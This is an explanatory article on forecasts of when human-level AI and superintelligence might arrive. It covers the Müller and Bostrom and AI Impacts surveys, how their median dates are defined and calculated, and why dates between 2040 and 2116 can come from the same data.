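# Forecasts of superintelligence between 2040 and 2050, and how those dates compare with human lifespans

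## What is being dated, and how to read a median date

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans in practically every cognitive field. Nobody has built it. Estimates of when somebody might do so come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of practiced forecasters and models that project recent progress forward. For more than a decade, many of these estimates have fallen in or close to the 2040s. Whether a person alive today can expect to live to such a date depends on their age and on exactly what the date refers to.

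Three forecasts from 2026 give dates for different milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from a panel of AI experts, who were asked in the spring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that 2027 would probably bring an AI system so good at research that a company would sooner give up all its human AI researchers than the system, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. The same month, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030.

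These dates are some twenty years apart partly because they answer three different questions, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, still reach very different dates.

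### The milestones

AGI has no agreed test. The Forecasting Research Institute's version requires a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do those tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and it may cost up to five times as much as the human labor. *My AI Opinions*, a blog post of one writer's forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, uses a simpler test: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Lifland and colleagues use "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which must beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of getting it before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. One is based on a system's score on a battery of human cognitive tests, on which the 2025 model GPT-5 reached 57%.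 Another is based on an economic or social change as large as the Industrial Revolution, regardless of the machine's abilities.

The most cited survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) rather than AGI. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. An older survey used the name HLMI for a much weaker standard, a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so two HLMI dates are comparable only if they share a definition.

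An electrician's job shows how much these tests can differ. Suppose that in 2035 an AI system can design a house's circuits, check them against the building code, order the parts and send the bill, but no robot can yet pull cable through a wall. The Forecasting Research Institute's test excludes electricians because wiring houses is mainly physical work, so AGI has arrived if the same system outperforms strong professionals in law, accounting, programming and the other desk jobs. HLMI and FAOL have not arrived, because installing the wiring is a task the machine cannot do and electrician is an occupation. Even if a capable robot became available, neither would be met if it cost twice an electrician's wage to run, because both require the machine to be cheaper than the worker. Grace and colleagues asked about physically wiring a new home, and their respondents' combined forecast gave a 50%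 chance that AI could do it within 17 years of the 2023 survey, or by about 2040.

The same example shows that superintelligence could arrive before HLMI, because most forecasters define superintelligence by thinking ability. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine could meet that definition and still be unable to wire a house. It would not meet the definition in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project page for the survey by Grace and colleagues, which requires AI to be "vastly better than humans at all professions", including electricians, and counts vastly cheaper as vastly better. Astral Codex Ten has two tests. One is AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and the other, much harder,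 is AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year if given laboratories and factories. Mowshowitz sets a lower bar and also applies the word to a system that can fully automate AI research.

### What a median leaves out

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each possible year rather than naming a single one. Adding these probabilities from the present up to a given year gives the chance that the milestone will have been reached by then. The median date is the year when this cumulative probability reaches 50%. The quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%, so half of the forecaster's probability lies between them.

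Astral Codex Ten's AGI forecast, for example, is 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is 2034, but the middle half of the forecast spans 18 years, and a quarter of it lies beyond 2045. The forecast is also lopsided, since the probability takes seven years to rise from 25% to 50% and another eleven to reach 75%. Most AI forecasts have this shape because the event cannot happen earlier than today and can always happen later.

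In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. The chance that HLMI becomes feasible in the median year itself, 2047, is therefore only about 2% on this forecast. A median of 2047 means that earlier and later dates are equally likely, so HLMI in 2032 or 2070 would not refute it.

The median is not the most likely single year, which is called the mode. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the mode falls before the median. Astral Codex Ten's most likely scenario, for example, has AGI in 2031, three years before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI progress runs away in 2027. That was the group's modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several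 newspapers mistakenly compared the old mode with a new median and reported a large delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares medians with medians. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a real delay but a smaller one than the newspapers reported.

A curve may also level off below 100%, if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never come. The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by splitting its question in two. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming that happens, a date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. People who quote the 2050 date usually leave out this condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to the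 later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to two separate questions, but allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 certainly makes the date later.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Published dates mostly come from groups rather than a single forecaster, and for a group "median" has a second meaning. A researcher can collect each person's median year, put the years in order and take the middle one. Half the group then gave an earlier year and half a later one, but the middle year doesn't show how sure any of them was.

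Two panels of a hundred people could both report a median date of 2045 while holding very different views. On the first panel, everyone gives 2045 but adds that it could easily be 2030 or 2070, so the members agree but are uncertain. On the second, half the members are nearly certain of 2030 and the other half are nearly certain of 2060. Their median is the midpoint, 2045, although none of them expects superintelligence to arrive that year. About half of the second panel must be badly wrong, and examining the members' reasons might show which half.

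Real panels contain both kinds of uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected forecasts from the same panel that later gave the 2050 date, which then had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. One question was whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous long-standing problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at only 30%. The two groups disagreed widely, and neither was certain. Close colleagues differ too. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote *AI 2027* together and work from a common model, but in January 2026 their median dates for AGI were December 2030 and January 2035, respectively.

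The panel's quartiles of 2039 and 2065 describe the uncertainty within a typical expert's forecast, so they do not mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by 2039. Grace and colleagues got their 2047 date by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year at which the average reached 50%. The date is therefore not any one respondent's median. The average combines respondents' uncertainty with the disagreement between them, and the two cannot be separated in the result. The shaded band around the average in their chart is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was about four times as large, which made the estimate of the average more precise. The narrower band does not show growing agreement, since individual answers stayed as scattered as before.

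### Feasible, available, in use

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when estimating the date of a milestone. They defined an individual task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, if it chose to. By that definition, wiring houses could become feasible in 2040 even if no robot electricians existed that year.

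Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, contrary to the instruction that respondents saw. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents made the same mistake. This might help explain the oddest result in their survey, a combined forecast of 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, though the two ought to arrive at nearly the same time. They do not claim to know the cause.

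Sarma and colleagues make a stronger argument when they divide the arrival of a technology into stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into products and ordinary work. Measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security come later still. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right. AI may spread faster than electric motors did, since software needs no new factory floor, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that the gap between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them will be less than ten years, and cites regulation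 as the main reason it could be longer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question falls somewhere between these stages. The system must be on sale, not just feasible, but nobody needs to have bought it. Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel will accept that AGI exists. If experts are slow to accept this, that year will be later than the year AGI arrives. Mowshowitz lists other events that people date when they discuss "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome and the point at which AI has taken over its own research and development. These events could happen years apart.

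### Dates in the 2040s are mostly dates for human-level AI

Most published medians in or near the 2040s are for machines that match or beat human workers, and few are for superintelligence. The survey's 2047 is for HLMI. The expert panel's 2050 is for AGI, as is the 2047 from the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. Beating human workers at every task is a demanding test, and a machine that passed it would be superhuman in the plain sense of the word, but it could pass by a small margin.

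AI Impacts asked separately how likely vastly superhuman AI would be soon after HLMI, supposing HLMI exists. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The probability of superintelligence therefore reaches 50% somewhere between two and thirty years after HLMI, but the survey contains no calendar date for it.

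## Surveys of AI researchers from 2012 to 2024

The range "2040-2050" comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports the results of an online questionnaire that the two Oxford philosophers sent out in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has since asked larger groups of researchers about a more demanding milestone, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023.

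Müller and Bostrom asked different people from those in the AI Impacts surveys, asked about an easier milestone, and combined the answers differently. The shift in dates from the 2040s to the 2060s and back therefore doesn't show a single profession changing its mind. The AI Impacts surveys are similar enough to compare with one another, and nearly all the movement among their three dates came in the fourteen months before October 2023.

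### Where "2040-2050" came from

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups. The first was the 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many doubted that AI would make easy progress. The second was the 111 people who attended two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012, where the usual view was that the field should go back to trying to build general intelligence. The third was the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

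Of the 549, 170 replied, or 31%. The response rate was 65% for the AGI conferences, 49% for the philosophy conference, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was writing to them, while most of the others probably did not. A few people belonged to more than one group and their answers counted once for each, so the 170 responses came from slightly fewer people.

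Müller and Bostrom asked when HLMI would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Respondents picked the years, between 2012 and 5000, by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or ticked a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because people associated them with particular camps. One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is.

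The authors later regretted the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could drive, sell, clean and do routine office work would cover a large share of the world's workers but only a small share of its professions. Two respondents with the same view of the technology could therefore have given quite different years.

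Across all respondents, the median years were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median 50% date was 2040 for the AGI conferences, 2048 for the philosophy conference, and 2050 for both the Greek association and the most-cited authors. The published summary gives the date as "around 2040-2050", which covers all four groups' medians. The combined median is at the early end of that range, pulled towards the AGI participants' date because they supplied 72 of the 170 answers.

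Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticized the sample on this ground. He pointed out that only the 29 respondents from the most-cited list were leading experts, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it early. The AGI group had also been the most willing to fill in the questionnaire. The criticism is fair, but leaving out the AGI conferences would have moved the median only to between 2048 and 2050, because a pooled median has to fall between the medians of the separate groups. That is eight to ten years later and still inside the published range. The philosophers, despite their doubts about AI, had a median two years earlier than that of the most-cited authors.

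The groups gave similar dates for a 10% chance of HLMI, all between 2020 and 2024. Their dates for a 90% chance differed much more, with the AGI participants giving 2065 and the Greek researchers giving 2093.

Individuals differed far more than groups did. The mean of the 50% dates was 2081, four decades after the median, because some people gave very late dates and nobody could answer earlier than 2012. Changing one of the 170 responses from 2040 to 3000 would raise the mean by almost six years but hardly affect the median. Seven respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Counting each "never" as a very late year would make the 90% date later and have less effect on the 50% date.

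Before giving dates, respondents chose one or more lines of research that they thought would contribute most to HLMI. The question was partly meant to make them think about what building it would involve. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks and 36% chose large-scale datasets. Neural networks trained on very large datasets later became the basis of the leading AI systems, so most respondents did not pick the approach that has since gone furthest. Their choices also had no relevant correlation with their dates; people who expected HLMI to come from brain science gave much the same years as those who expected it to come from faster computers. This makes it harder to treat the dates as technical forecasts, which should depend on the expected route to HLMI.

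Smaller polls had already produced similar dates. In 2009, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2040 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation, and 2045 for one that does research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At another Oxford conference in 2011, 35 people gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Attendees were more skeptical at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is much harder than doing most jobs, which must explain part of the contrast. The very different audience may explain the rest.

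The dates from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 questionnaire are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not superintelligence. They asked separately about the step from HLMI to superintelligence, and asked for probabilities rather than a year.

### The AI Impacts surveys

For the first AI Impacts survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers contacted people who had published papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of 1,634 authors, 352 (21%) replied. This method misses engineers who do not publish, but it samples the profession better than conference guest lists do because it removes the organizers' acquaintances from the sample. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

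The 2016 respondents put the 50% date for HLMI at 2061, two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. Walsh had suggested that advances in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might lead people to expect HLMI sooner than they had in 2012. AI Impacts set a much harder test for HLMI, so the later date does not show that experts had become more pessimistic. The surveys also used different samples and calculations, so nobody can say how much of the gap reflects a difference of opinion.

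A 2019 survey gave the initials HLMI a third definition. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked machine learning researchers about machines that could together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition allows machines to fall short on up to a tenth of tasks, perhaps including those that need the most dexterity. It also fixes the human standard at 2019, so the target doesn't rise if workers get better at their jobs by using AI.

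The second and third AI Impacts surveys kept most of the 2016 questions. In 2022, 738 authors from the same two conferences replied. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues extended the survey to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies. They asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor. Half the respondents estimated the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability after a given number of years.

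The years below are those by which each survey's respondents gave a 50% chance of the milestone.

| Survey | Who replied | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, from four groups | 2040 (easier definition) | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors, two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors, two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
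| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors, six venues | 2047 | 2116 |

The puzzling gap between the two right-hand columns is more than sixty years in every AI Impacts survey. Depending on which column a person quotes, the same survey can show that researchers expect machines to outdo human workers within a generation (HLMI) or next century (the other column). The HLMI date appears far more often in public discussion. It comes from a larger sample, but Grace and colleagues do not claim that it is more accurate.

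*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' paper on the 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that expectations moved earlier again, so 2047 is best quoted as the 2023 result rather than researchers' current view.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. The 2022 survey preceded ChatGPT's launch. By October 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Claude, along with two widely publicized open letters warning about AI and the first serious government efforts to regulate it. The survey cannot separate the effect of better systems from the effect of a year of heavy publicity about them.

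The 2023 survey may have produced earlier dates than the 2022 survey because it reached different people. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion. Geography made more difference, as respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. But even a rise of twenty percentage points in their share of the sample would have moved the overall date by only about two years. Question format does not account for the change either. People asked to give probabilities for fixed years consistently produce later dates, and in 2023 even they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

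The shift therefore looks real, but the thirteen-year figure overstates it. Many other forecasts in the same survey moved much less. Thirty-two questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, were the same in both years. The 50% dates moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved by two years, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date for full automation of labor moved by 48 years. In general, more distant dates moved more.

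Much of this pattern follows from the shape of the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the chance of full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, an average of half a percentage point a year. At that rate, the 50% date moves about a decade earlier if respondents become only five points more confident. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for full automation had moved 26 years further into the future while the HLMI date hardly changed, so the full automation date is too unstable to measure changes in opinion.

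The HLMI curve is steeper, but the same reasoning applies. In 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives a chance of about a third by 2047, while the 2023 respondents put it at a half. That is a considerable change in one year, but much less dramatic than a headline saying that human-level AI had come thirteen years closer.

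Most respondents thought progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, but the typical respondent had worked in that area for only five years. Many had entered AI during the deep learning boom and had never worked through one of the field's slow periods. They know the current methods well, but they may also be inclined to expect the boom to continue.

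### How far apart individual researchers are

A single date obscures wide disagreement among the 1,714 respondents. When Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of the individual forecasts behind the average, some lines rose steeply within a few years and others were still low after several decades. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis of the same data, considers several changes to the way the project presents its results. The change it recommends most confidently is showing the range of responses, which it rates as highly important for public understanding. This would make the disagreement clear without altering the headline number, as some of the other proposals would.

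Researchers seem only partly aware of how widely their forecasts differ. The survey asked 671 people to compare their own view of HLMI's timing with that of a typical colleague. Only 10% reported a lot of disagreement, while 46% reported a moderate amount and 44% reported little. People whose answers lie decades apart can't all be close to the typical view. Perhaps they seldom discuss dates with colleagues, or perhaps many hold their own date so loosely that they don't see a twenty-year gap as disagreement. If the second explanation is right, a respondent who wrote 2045 may have had no strong objection to 2065.

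The average forecast can be useful even when individual forecasts vary widely. When people make independent errors, averaging cancels some of them out, and the average of a large group can be closer to the truth than most of its members' answers. But AI researchers read the same papers and saw the same product launches, so they probably share many of their errors, and averaging more replies would not remove those.

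Answers to another 2023 question suggest where respondents might share an error. Asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, these computer scientists most often chose work like their own. Computing and mathematics received 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. Respondents also expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, longer than before it could install the wiring in a new house. They may have been right, since they know better than anyone what the research involves. But people in many occupations see the hidden difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's, and a survey limited to one profession cannot correct for that.

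Grace and colleagues write that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses, but are experts in AI, not forecasting. The researchers may have no special knowledge of the money, politics and regulation that also affect the pace of progress. The authors present the survey as one piece of evidence to consider alongside trend projections, economic models and the judgments of experienced forecasters.

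### The age of the answers

More recent surveys have focused on other subjects. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest such sample so far, to learn their attitudes to a range of issues and whether the loudest voices in the public debate represent them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold that view whether they expect superintelligence in 2030 or in 2060, so the result doesn't show when they expect it.

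The most recent forecast in the table is therefore more than three years old. Its respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the systems released since, and even those who answered in 2024 did so before any of the AI results of 2026. Recent progress alone is not enough to work out what researchers would answer today, because their expectations have not closely followed advances in the technology. AI advanced a great deal between 2016 and 2022, yet the HLMI date barely changed. Over the next fourteen months, it moved thirteen years earlier.

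## How a survey's median date is calculated, and how much the method changes it

The choice of method alone can change the median date by more than the thirteen years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The answers AI Impacts collected in October 2023 give a 50% date for human-level AI of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on which version of the question an analyst uses and how they combine the replies. Someone born in 1990 would turn 50 in the earliest of those years and 126 in the latest.

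### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues assigned people at random to one of two question formats. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The questions about occupations used 50 years instead of 40. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

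The team then removed 555 inconsistent answers, which gave an event a lower probability over a longer period, such as 50% within ten years but 30% within twenty. They kept answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom had left out of their averages, and entered them as 100 million years.

Next, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gave them a probability for every year. They used the gamma distribution, whose shape depends on only two numbers, so a curve can match two points exactly but often misses at least one of the three. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can represent the belief that HLMI may never come only as a very late date. Finally, the team averaged the probabilities across all the curves for each year. The survey's date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

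The curve fitting looks like the weakest step. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post about the results, Joshua Blake was suspicious of the fitting and asked for a test of how much it mattered. Tom Adamczewski ran one later that year in a reanalysis for AI Impacts. He found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When he switched to curves that pass through all three points, however, the combined forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

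The raw answers support him on HLMI. The half of respondents who gave probabilities gave HLMI an average chance of 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40. A straight line between those two figures crosses 50% after about 35 years, and the fitted curves cross it after 34. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) depends more on the curves. The latest year these respondents considered was 2073, and on average they gave FAOL only a 25% chance by then. Their contribution to the 2116 date therefore comes from extending the curves four decades past 2073.

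### Three invented respondents

Averaging the curves changes the median date more than fitting them does. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses straight lines instead of gamma curves and starts everyone at 0% in 2023.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2060 |
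|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2035 | 2075 | 60% | 75% |
| Ben | 2035 | 2045 | 2085 | 50% | 65% |
| Carla | 2060 | 2130 | 2200 | 6% | 10% |
| Average | | | | 39% | 50% |

Müller and Bostrom would put the three 50% dates in order and take the middle one, Ben's 2045. AI Impacts would average the three people's probabilities for each year. The average for 2045 is only 39%, because Carla thinks HLMI is so unlikely by then. It doesn't reach 50% until 2060, fifteen years later than Ben's date.

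The average also depends on how sure people are. If Ana grew more confident and moved her 90% date from 2075 to 2050, the average would reach 50% in about 2049 instead of 2060, even though nobody had changed their 50% date. The median would stay at 2045.

How late the latest answers are has little effect on either method, but a few very late answers can dominate a simple average of the dates. In the real survey, people who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL had a median answer of 70 years and a mean answer of 784,000 years. With "never" entered as 100 million years, fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce that mean.

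In the example, averaging gives a later date than the median for a 50% chance, but an earlier one for a 20% chance. Because of Ana's forecast, the average reaches 20% about three years before Ben does. Ben reaches 80% in 2075, but the average can't reach it until Carla's probability is at least 40%, which happens after 2110. Adamczewski found that for every milestone he plotted, the median gives later dates than the average at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, which makes the group look more certain. For the 2023 answers, the two methods happen to give very similar 50% dates.

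Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the average. The average has the drawback of muting strong opinions. If one person gives a probability of 10% and another gives 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to about 5%. A well-known alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, is more sensitive to such differences and would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use it without altering the data, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. Such certainty about the distant future may also be overconfidence, in which case it is useful to mute it.

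### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The two question formats produce answers that differ by a factor of two, even though a person who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years could express that by filling in either the year or the probability. Among people who filled in years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among people who filled in probabilities, the median answers were 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years.

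After curve fitting and averaging, the 50% date is 2040 for people who filled in years and 2057 for people who filled in probabilities. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, which were nearly equal in size, to get the published date of 2047. Nobody has shown that the correct date lies between the two. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found the same effect in all its prediction questions in 2016. Its authors averaged the formats because earlier research had not clearly shown which was more accurate.

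The cause is uncertain too. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years printed in the question may take HLMI to be a matter of decades, while those who see an empty box have no such hint. The effect is strong even for ordinary jobs. Among people who filled in probabilities, the median view was that retail sales had a 50% chance of being automated by 2043. Among people who filled in years, about 85% gave that date or an earlier one.

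The question format can even determine whether opinion seems to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed 49 people in 2019 who had also taken the 2016 survey, and their combined HLMI date appeared to move from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among those who filled in probabilities (p = 0.03) but not among those who filled in years (p = 0.86).

The question format also affects comparisons with the older "2040-2050" estimate. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the format that produces earlier dates, and took the median answer. The closest 2023 equivalent is the median answer of 20 years, or 2043. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, but for a much easier version of HLMI. On this comparison, the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to beat people at everything at about the time the earlier group had expected machines to match typical people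 in most professions. The samples were different, so this is only a rough guide to how far opinion moved.

### All tasks and all occupations

The wording of the milestone changes the median date the most. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL) when the same is true of every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon afterwards. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions in the 2016 survey as logically equivalent in wording, but the median forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and about 120 years for FAOL. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

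AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But it chose those people at random, and groups of this size should hold similar opinions, so the difference in their answers must come from the questions or what surrounded them.

The first of two differences that Grace and colleagues point to is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the FAOL question could allow for a war or a collapse. This can't explain much of the gap between the answers. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12% chance. If the instruction alone accounted for that gap, respondents would have to believe there was nearly a two-in-three chance of a disaster within 20 years that would stop machines from reaching that level.

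The other difference is the order of the questions. Before they reached FAOL, respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen, so they had just been thinking about the hardest case when they considered all occupations together. People answering the HLMI question had no such prompt, and may have pictured a broad range of ordinary tasks instead of the hardest one. This explanation seems more promising, as does the possibility that some people answered about adoption despite the instructions. Respondents may also see a job as more than the tasks that make it up. An experiment that varied the order of the questions could test whether it affects the answers.

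Other questions in the survey provide a rough check on these dates. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the HLMI date and far from the FAOL date. Most respondents thought progress had sped up, so a straight line probably gives too late a date for their own areas. But AI could reach human level in areas such as speech recognition without reaching it in everything.

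### Combining the two questions

Adamczewski argues that if the two questions are versions of one question, the survey should produce one answer. AI Impacts already combines the answers of people who filled in years with those of people who filled in probabilities, and he sees no good reason not to combine the two questions as well. He also thinks publishing two dates lets people choose whichever one suits them. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

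He pooled the answers to both questions and gave each question equal weight, although more than twice as many people had answered the one about HLMI. He then took the median probability for each year. The table compares his result with those from the original method, which he reran for each question separately. His rerun gave 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
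|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The median expert in the pooled data gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline figure is a 50% chance by almost the same date as the first of these. Adamczewski advises against quoting 2073 by itself and prefers to quote the 20% and 80% dates, because they show the uncertainty.

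Adamczewski also reports that the middle half of the experts' probabilities ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Part of this spread comes from the questions, since two people with identical views might give very different answers if they received different versions. He acknowledges that one could say expert opinion on the subject is unstable, or even undefined, instead of saying that the experts disagree.

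Pooling is reasonable when nobody knows which of the two questions works better, and Adamczewski is moderately confident that it is an improvement. But it assumes that both deserve equal trust. If people gave late dates for occupations because they had adoption in mind, or had just been thinking about the hardest job, then pooling carries that error into the result, and the HLMI answers are a better guide to when the technology will exist. The median could also move a long way with a modest change in the answers about FAOL, because for 2080 and 2100 they form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with few people in between.

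### Who answered

None of these calculations can correct for the people who did not reply. In 2023, AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses and received answers from 15% of them. A commenter on Grace's forum post, lilly, argued that researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The commenter noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. The objection is mainly about the survey's risk estimates, but it would also apply to the dates if worried researchers expect HLMI sooner.

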